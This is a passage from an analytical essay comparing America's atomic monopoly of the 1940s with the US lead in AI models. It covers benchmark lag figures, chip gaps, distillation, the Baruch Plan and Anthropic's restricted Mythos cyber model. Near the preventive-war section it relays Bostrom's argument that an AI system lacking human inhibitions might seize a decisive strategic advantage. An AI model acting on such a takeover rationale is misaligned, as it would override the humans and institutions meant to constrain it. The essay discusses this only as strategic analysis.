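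Others have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI averages the lag of open-weight models over time on its own combined index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at hacking. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions are not available to the companies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

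| Measured by | Model or models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | combined index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models since January 2026 | combined index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | open-weight models | length of task | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open-weight models | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open-weight models | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |
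| Barry | best open-weight model | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 tests in five subjects | about 8 months |

Most of these figures are for open-weight models, which are not quite the same as Chinese models. Some Chinese companies keep their best work private, and some open-weight models are American.

CAISI has the most careful method. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance that a model gets a question right is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5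 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, but DeepSeek had chosen which tests to report. CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results, and it included some questions that no company could have trained on. The measured gap also depended on the subject. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, as these contests had become too easy to separate the two. In a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

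The gap in hacking looks larger still. The British and American governments tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Raschka puts the same model only 95 days behind when it came out, but that estimate uses a general index, which doesn't show how far ahead the Americans were in hacking.

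At the other extreme, Rogelberg (2026) reported in April on a Stanford study under the headline *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. The article appeared within about two weeks of CAISI's eight-month figure.

### Whether the lead is growing

Raschka's figures, which go back to 2024, show that the American lead has so far renewed itself rather than run out. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in the summer of 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. Followers have matched each level within months but have not caught up in more than two years. This puts the lead closer to the 49-month case than to the 8-month one in the comparison of racing with bargaining.

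A lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public. Twenty-nine days later, the same model was 93 days behind. A company that releases a model every three months, each two months behind at release, will be five months behind just before its next release. This effect alone may account for much of the difference between Raschka's release-day figures and Epoch AI's average of four months.

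Forecasts disagree about whether the lead will shrink or grow. Mozilla estimated in September that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as chip controls tightened and American companies cracked down on distillation. I don't have much confidence in either forecast.

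### The gap in computing power

The gap in chips is far wider than any of these lags. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They judged which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

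The estimate is rough. Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

Total output is a better measure of the gap between the US and China than a comparison of single sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compared the two companies' total output and found that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, which agrees with the 4 percent that Anthropic cited for 2026. The gap may well grow. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit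 of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Nvidia would produce about 99 times as much computing power as Huawei.

These figures leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad. Even so, it is surprising that a country with so few chips can stay only months behind. One reason is that following takes less computing than leading. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and it scored nearly as well five months later. Epoch AI marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative. The follower knows that such a model can be built and roughly how, much as a reader of the Smyth Report knew about the bomb.

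### Copying a leader's model

Distillation, or training a model on a better model's outputs, lets a follower learn directly from the leader. The follower's engineers need an account with the leader and some way to hide what they are doing, but they don't need to steal files. The leader has already done much of the expensive work of finding out what a good answer looks like.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated distillation methods to make up for their shortage of chips, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, while Anthropic separately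 blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against its own models. None of these disclosures shows how much of China's progress comes from distillation, so nobody can say how far behind Chinese companies would be without it.

Stopping distillation is difficult because every leading company has to block it at once. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China* reports that Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. But distillation works only on models the follower can access, so a company that relied on it entirely would always be somewhat behind. That fits the steady lag in Raschka's figures quite well, though several other explanations would too.

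Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) would be a much bigger shock. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could take an unreleased model, which would immediately cut the lag from months to zero. A forecast of the American lead based on chip production leaves out this possibility, as Groves's forecasts left out the spies.

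### Matching a score and using a model

A follower that matches a leader's score may still be unable to use its model on the same scale. Each running copy of a model occupies chips, so a country with 25 times as many chips as another could run about 25 times as many copies of the same model, whether to search for holes in software or to do research. The Soviets were similarly limited in August 1949, when they had matched the Trinity test but had no stockpile.

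In ordinary commercial use, the country with less capable models can have the advantage. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight model is three points behind the best closed one at 60 percent of the price. Plenty of businesses will accept that tradeoff. A country could be eight months behind in building models and still have its models used by more businesses worldwide.

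Public tests also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If an American company finished a model three months before selling it, and a Chinese rival released its own as soon as it was finished, the real lead would be three months longer than the published one. The people in Washington and Beijing who most need to know the length of the lead would then underestimate it.

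## What the monopoly bought the United States

In the 1940s, secrecy made the American lead in atomic bombs look bigger than it was, whereas secrecy about unreleased models may lead governments to underestimate a lead in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) includes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, complained about the secrecy. He asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", and said that only a few officials and senior officers knew. For more than half of the monopoly, the actual number was closer to five than to fifty.

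### The stockpile

The government released its early stockpile figures only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The Department of Energy's table (DOE 1993) gives the number of bombs at the end of each year. Some reference works, including Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, print higher numbers. The official series is probably better, since its yearly figures for bombs built and retired add up to its totals.

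| End of year | Bombs (official) | Built that year (official) | Combined power in tons of TNT (official) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 40,000 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 180,000 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 260,000 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 million | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 million | 235 |

The last row is for four months after the Soviet test, so the United States had fewer than 170 bombs when its monopoly ended.

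Even the low numbers overstate the stockpile, because each bomb in it was a set of parts. When the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over from the Manhattan Project at the start of 1947, it found enough parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. The commission left the number out of its written report, so its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman in person on 3 April. He noted in his diary that the number came as a shock. Two weeks later they met again, with the secretaries of war and the navy, to discuss how much bomb material the plants were making and who should get it. *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* records that Truman asked whether the supply of ore had improved.

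Groves had warned in 1945 that the laboratory would fall apart if its scientists went home, and many of them did. The reactors at Hanford were also wearing out, and managers had shut one down to preserve it. The stockpile grew quickly only after Pacific tests in the spring of 1948 proved designs that needed less material per bomb.

The United States would also have struggled to use the bombs it had. In 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 B-29 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, all in one unit at Roswell, New Mexico. It took 39 men two days to assemble a bomb, which was so big that the crew had to park the aircraft over a pit to load it. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his bombers to stage a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and none of them completed the mission as planned.

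None of this would have mattered to diplomacy if Stalin had believed the arsenal was large. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report (Atomic Archive copy) said publicly in March 1946 that the country had a strategic stockpile. At the time, it had fewer than ten bombs. But Klaus Fuchs had told the Soviets roughly how much uranium-235 and plutonium the Americans were making, so they could work out an upper limit on the number of bombs.

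### What an atomic attack would have done

In October 1948 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what their planned atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), known as the Harmon Report, is dated 12 May 1949, the day the Soviets lifted the Berlin blockade.

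The war plan for the year from July 1948, code-named Trojan, called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. Halfway through that year, the country had 50 bombs, fewer than one per area.

Assuming that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, the officers expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. Oil refineries would suffer most, and Soviet forces would soon run short of aviation fuel.

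They did not think this would win the war. They expected the Soviet government to keep control, and most of its people to hate the United States and want to fight harder. Above all, the attack would not "seriously" impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would weaken later as fuel and equipment ran out, but nobody could say when, because the Americans knew little about Soviet stocks. The war planners thought the Soviets might by then have overrun most of Western Europe.

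Harmon and colleagues still recommended preparing to use as many bombs as possible, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, though they called the predictions about Soviet morale no more than informed opinion.

The United States could threaten the Soviet Union with terrible punishment but could not stop it from taking Paris, so its position was much weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. A president who carried out the threat could expect to lose the countries he was trying to protect, at least for a while, and Stalin could also see this.

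### Atomic diplomacy in London, Iran and Berlin

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, wanted to have the bomb "in his hip pocket" when he met the other foreign ministers in London in September 1945. He wanted the Soviets to accept more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria before the Allies signed peace treaties with those countries. He made no formal threat. At a reception early in the conference, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Everybody laughed when Byrnes answered that Southerners carried their artillery in their pockets, and that he would pull out an atomic bomb if Molotov didn't stop stalling.

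Molotov conceded nothing and the conference broke up on 2 October without an agreement. Byrnes concluded that the Russians didn't scare. In December he went to Moscow and promised to recognise both governments if each took in two opposition ministers, which left the Communists in charge. He gave way while the United States was still the only country with the bomb, so the bomb apparently gave it very little leverage on this question. The historian David Holloway thinks it may have made the Soviets more stubborn, because Stalin was determined not to look frightened.

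The Soviet withdrawal from Iran in 1946 is the best-known supposed success of the monopoly. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war and were supposed to leave by 2 March. Instead they stayed and protected a separatist government in the province of Azerbaijan. The United States sent a diplomatic protest and backed Iran's complaint to the United Nations Security Council. The Soviets announced in late March that they would withdraw, and they had left by early May.

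In 1952 Truman told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum to leave Iran, but his staff explained the same day that he had been speaking loosely. In 1980 Time published Senator Henry Jackson's claim that Truman had threatened to drop the bomb unless the Soviets left within 48 hours. Historians have searched the American records and found no such message. Stalin had other reasons to leave. The Iranian prime minister had promised him a joint oil company, though the Iranian parliament later refused to approve it. Stalin also wrote to the separatist leader in Iran that keeping Soviet troops there gave Britain and the United States an excuse to keep their own troops in places like Egypt and China. He might have feared the bomb as well, but these reasons are enough to explain the withdrawal.

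The Soviets blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948 to make the Western powers withdraw their new currency and drop their plans for a West German state. In July the United States sent 60 B-29s to Britain, and newspapers described them as the kind of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima. But none of the planes could carry an atomic bomb, and the bombs stayed in the United States. That month Truman refused to hand the stockpile over to the military, telling his advisers that "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women and children.

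The blockade continued for ten more months. Stalin ended it after the airlift had kept the city fed and heated through a winter and a Western embargo had hurt East German industry. The bombers may have helped deter him from shooting down the transport planes, which would have been easy, but there is no sign that he intended to. The lasting effect of the deployment was that Britain, which had agreed to host American bombers in peacetime, continued to do so.

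In these cases the bomb may have helped the United States hold what it already had, but there is no good evidence that it made the Soviets give anything up.

### Whether nuclear threats work

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked for the same pattern in many more cases. They used a distinction that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in 1960 between *deterrence*, which means discouraging a country from doing something, and *compellence*, which means making it change what it is already doing or give something up. Most earlier research had dealt with deterrence, so Sechser had built a collection of compellent threats, described in *Militarized Compellent Threats*.

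Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, compared the results of more than 200 of these threats, made between 1918 and 2001. They included every threat by a country with nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone mentioned the weapons. They explain in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, that people who believe in nuclear coercion think the bomb helps even when its owner doesn't mention it.

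The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* gives the book's main figures for 210 threats. Countries with nuclear weapons made about 50 of the threats and succeeded ten times, or 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for countries without nuclear weapons. When a country with nuclear weapons threatened one without them, as the United States did in the 1940s, it succeeded only 16 percent of the time.

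The 12-percentage-point gap could easily be luck, because with about 50 threats in one group and 160 in the other, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 7 points. The data therefore don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they do count against any large advantage from having them.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that a threat works best when the country making it could simply seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat cheaply. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. Put as a formula, a government should give in when

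chance that the threat is carried out × loss if it is > value of what it must give up.

The bomb makes a threatened loss enormous but can also make the threat very unlikely to be carried out. Suppose Stalin thought an atomic attack would be 50 times worse for him than losing Romania. He should have given in if he thought refusing carried more than a 2 percent chance of an attack. He had good reason to think the chance was lower, because Americans were very unlikely to start another world war over the makeup of Romania's cabinet.

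The most frightened countries may give way before anyone threatens them, so the collection would miss the bomb's greatest successes. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this and got the same result, but no correction can fully account for threats that nobody made. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2019), three reviewers praised the book highly but disagreed about where it went wrong.

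Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, reached a different conclusion in the same issue of the journal, finding that the country with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis (CNAS 2014). But he studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so his result is about superiority, not monopoly.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined a smaller set of 19 episodes in which a country explicitly used its nuclear weapons to threaten, for example by putting forces on alert. Ten succeeded, according to the Center for Security Policy Studies (2017). This is the most favourable figure for nuclear threats, and a much better rate than for ordinary threats, but governments probably make such threats only when they care a great deal about the outcome, which alone would help them win.

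In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find that nuclear compellence works about 30 percent of the time, and argue that it should work better when one side can do far more nuclear damage than the other. This suggests that the United States had less bargaining power in 1947, when it had 13 bombs, than in the early 1950s. It had 841 by the end of 1952, although by then the Soviets had bombs too.

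### Cheap defence and the recovery of Europe

The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to 1.6 million two years later, while annual military spending fell from $83 billion to $13 billion. The Soviet army remained much larger than the Western forces in Europe. If the bomb let the United States safely disarm this far, it saved a great deal of money and labour.

The monopoly probably deserves only part of the credit for America's rapid demobilisation after the war. Soldiers wanted to go home, and held protests in early 1946 when the army was slow to send them. Congress wanted lower taxes. The country had also disarmed after 1918, without a bomb. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people, was demobilising too, and may never have planned to attack. But Americans could not be sure of that, and the bomb made it easier to live with the uncertainty. After the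 Soviets got the bomb and war broke out in Korea, American military spending roughly quadrupled in three years. The Soviet bomb and the war came so close together that nobody can say how much of the increase was due to the end of the monopoly.

Forrestal's argument for spending money on recovery instead of soldiers applies best to the Marshall Plan, which gave Western Europe about $13 billion from 1948. The bomb made it seem reasonable to spend the money on factories and farms before rebuilding Europe's armies. It didn't persuade Congress to pass the plan. The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, which happened during the US monopoly, did more to persuade Congress.

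The case that the bomb helped the United States is a little stronger for NATO, which twelve countries founded in April 1949. The Americans were promising to defend countries without having enough troops to do it, and the bomb was the main reason to believe them. A few days before the signing, Churchill said in Boston that without the American bomb, Europe would already have been Communist and London under bombardment. He could not know this, and he had for years been urging the Americans to keep the bomb, but many European leaders shared his view, and the alliance depended on what they believed.

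Both achievements lasted well beyond August 1949. They are the strongest evidence that a short lead can be worth having if the leader builds something else under its protection. The monopoly did not stop the Soviets from taking control of Eastern Europe or the Communists from winning the civil war in China, and nobody has shown how it could have.

### Preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to use its bombs before the Soviets had any. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic country would not let any power it didn't fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of one that tried. In April 1948 Churchill told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had worked on the plutonium bomb, reportedly favoured attacking at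 once.

Hendrycks and colleagues' paper on deterrence in AI includes Bertrand Russell among those who proposed preventive strikes, but what he proposed is disputed. From 1945 he argued that only a world government with a monopoly of force could prevent a nuclear war, and that the Americans should press the Soviets to join one, threatening war if necessary. He expected Stalin to give in. In a private letter of 1948 he wrote that a war would be worthwhile even if it led to the destruction of Western Europe. That November, newspapers reported his speech to schoolboys in London as a call to attack Russia.

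Russell denied for years that he had ever supported preventive war, then told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that he had, and that he didn't regret it. He also agreed that anyone who threatens war must be prepared to have their bluff called. The philosopher Ray Perkins defends him by arguing that he wanted a conditional threat and never an unprovoked attack. That distinction is fair, but it would have done little to reassure the Soviets, since Russell's condition was that they give up their military independence.

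Truman never came close to attacking. He thought preventive war was a crime, and called it "the weapon of dictators" in a September 1950 broadcast. His 13 bombs also could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to build its own, partly because American intelligence did not know where all the plants were. Harmon's officers expected that the Soviet army could still advance even after an attack with ten times as many bombs. The Americans would then have had to invade and occupy an enormous country, probably without help from their allies. Officials who expected no Soviet bomb before 1953 also saw no need to hurry.

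The idea of preventive war became more popular after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace", and the government disowned his speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic plants in a week if ordered to.

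Marc Trachtenberg's 1988 essay *A "Wasting Asset"* examines American thinking about preventive war between 1949 and 1954, when officials worried constantly that their nuclear advantage was running out. NSC 68, a government study of April 1950, rejected preventive war but warned that by 1954 the Soviets might have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack. Trachtenberg found that, despite this fear, the Americans were cautious in 1950 because they thought they were too weak for a major war. They grew bolder around 1953, when rearmament had given them a great advantage. As late as September 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a letter whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but he firmly rejected the idea the next year.

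The United States was most dominant several years after it lost its monopoly, because it had hundreds of bombs and the means to deliver them while the Soviets had few of either. If AI is similar, the most dangerous time for the follower might come after its models have caught up in quality, while the leader has many more chips to run its own on.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the phrase *decisive strategic advantage*, wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the United States may have had such an advantage in these years, or may have been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and destroyed every rival nuclear programme as it appeared, or used the bomb to negotiate a world government strong enough to ban all other nuclear programmes. It did neither, and Bostrom suggests that human leaders often leave such advantages unused because they dislike big gambles, are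 unsure of their own strength, follow rules against aggression, or can't get their own institutions to agree. He thinks an AI system would be more likely to use a decisive advantage because it might have none of these inhibitions.

Bostrom's argument about AI is good, but the 1940s are a weaker example of restraint than they first appear. Restraint matters most when a country has the power to act, and until 1949 the United States probably didn't. The years around 1953 are a better example, because Eisenhower had a large arsenal when he considered war and decided against it.

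### Mythos and a lead of months

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide what to do with a lead that it expected to lose within 6 to 18 months. Its new model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not sell the model to the public. The aim was to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Selected organisations would get access through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

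A partner runs the model on its own code, and the model looks for flaws and often shows how an attacker could use them. People then check that each flaw is real and someone writes a patch to fix it, but defenders gain nothing until users install the patch.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

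Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. People had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported only about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

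In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic publicity move. He found it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched, objected that Anthropic would not publish the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a fair answer on the details, because the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw so that attackers can't use it first. That wait also explains some of the missing patches.

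Schneier's claim about other models was wrong in April but less so within weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos on a set of shorter expert tasks, scoring 71.4 percent against 68.6 percent (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

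Ten attempts are too few to separate 2 successes from 3. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos had succeeded 6 times out of 10 and was the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. So Anthropic may still have been ahead, but it did not have a monopoly. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, which doesn't mean it was seven months ahead of its nearest competitor.

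OpenAI is American and also restricted its strongest hacking tools, so the defenders' head start depended more on how soon somebody released an equally good model that anyone could download. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and described the gap as time for defenders to prepare. That month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency.

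In mid-August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating the best models that Anthropic and OpenAI sold to the public. It still trailed them at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai wrote in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected, though Axios reported that the company had trained it for hacking. Z.ai gave security partners two weeks to test the model before releasing the weights publicly, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

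That gave everyone access to a model close to Mythos less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, sooner than even the company's shortest estimate. By then, the 90-day period had run out only for flaws Anthropic had reported by about the end of May. For flaws reported later, maintainers were still within the normal time for writing a patch when attackers got a comparable model.

What happened next is hard to judge. In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and little had changed, so an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed, and thieves appeared to have stolen a very large sum from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly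 stood by his view but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He still expected an expensive period of repair and no collapse. He also described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, which Mozilla had spent the spring repairing with Mythos.

Lambert may be right that an earlier release would have been survivable, but the comparison is unfair to Glasswing. Defenders had been using Mythos for over four months by the time GLM-5.3 came out, and their patches may explain some of the calm he noticed. Nobody can measure how many attacks those patches prevented.

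Like the Marshall Plan, software repairs outlast the lead, because later models can't exploit a flaw that everyone has patched. Anthropic's partners could find flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that the company would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to getting patches written and installed.

Anthropic has kept the restriction for newer models in a different form. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, while only approved users get Mythos 5.1, which will do more of the sensitive work in security and biology. With each new model, the approved defenders get a head start that lasts until someone else releases an equally capable model without the safeguards.

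## Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the United States made its only detailed offer to give up its atomic monopoly in exchange for an agreement. A board of consultants had drafted the plan that spring, and Bernard Baruch changed it before he presented it to the United Nations. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. More than three years of talks did little to bring the two governments closer.

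### An authority to own the mines

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe think he did this partly to keep the subject out of the hands of Congress. The committee took its ideas from consultants led by David Lilienthal, then head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government company that built dams and power stations. General Groves tried and failed to get his own advisers appointed instead. The consultants' work came out in March as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, names Oppenheimer as its main author.

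The consultants thought that promises and inspections would fail to stop countries from making bombs if every country could develop atomic energy. Wu (1972) sets out their reasons in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. Much of the work is the same for electricity and bombs, so inspectors would have to follow the uranium from the mine to the finished product and guess what the operators meant to do with it. That would take many highly trained people, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were watching. The consultants also expected crowds of foreign officials to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". And each government would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

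The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the world's mines for uranium and thorium (another metal from which reactors can make bomb material) and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Only the authority would be allowed to mine uranium, so a country that opened its own mine would break the agreement whatever it planned to do with the ore, and nobody would need to judge its intentions. The violation would also come early, because mining is the first step towards a bomb. The consultants thought the job would be manageable because they believed uranium occurred only in unusual geological conditions, but the Soviet search for ore soon showed that they were wrong.

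Countries could keep safer activities, such as power stations, if they used "denatured" fuel, which is uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope to make it useless in a bomb. Denaturing was the weakest technical idea in the report. Groves and several scientists attacked it soon after publication, and the consultants had admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could undo it.

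The consultants proposed no punishments. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single power would end up with all of them if the agreement collapsed. The consultants thought a government that seized the plants on its own soil would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and the other countries could go to war in the meantime. Acheson and Lilienthal accepted that the plan would only give warning, because they thought absolute security was impossible.

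### What Baruch changed

Truman picked Baruch, a wealthy financier, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch said he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. He kept its proposed international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He added that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it.

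Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the punishments, which they thought unworkable. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz also had doubts when Baruch consulted them. Baruch replied that the year of warning might turn out to be three months and that there would be no time for a debate. It isn't clear where he got the three-month figure. He had wanted to propose disarmament for all weapons, but Byrnes had told him to stick to atomic ones. Wu suggests that Baruch made the atomic plan as strict as he could to make up for it.

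The veto let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block action. American officials had insisted on it when they helped write the UN Charter, because they would not let other countries order American troops into a war. Baruch was asking the Soviets, who expected to lose most votes at the United Nations, to give it up on the subject that mattered most to them.

Baruch gained very little by insisting that no country could veto punishments for violations. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if the agreement broke down, cooperation at the United Nations would break down too, and a veto would hardly matter. The only real punishment for a great power was war, and the UN Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves without asking the Security Council.

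The veto mattered more to the Soviets because of a deal they had made six months earlier. At a meeting in Moscow in December 1945, Byrnes had asked them to accept control in stages. According to Wu, they agreed mainly because the Western governments agreed to tie the new UN Atomic Energy Commission closely to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. Baruch kept the stages but tried to take back much of what the Soviets had received in return.

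### Gromyko's reply

On 19 June Gromyko proposed a treaty to ban the making and use of atomic weapons. Every country would destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Breaking the treaty would be a crime against humanity, but each government would set the penalties in its own laws. The Security Council would oversee two committees, one to exchange scientific information and the other to make sure countries complied, and the veto would apply to both.

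| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | the authority owns them | private companies may run them under the authority's supervision | no international ownership |
| Plants that can make bomb material | the authority runs them | the authority owns or manages them | no international ownership |
| Punishment | none proposed | certain and immediate | each country's own laws |
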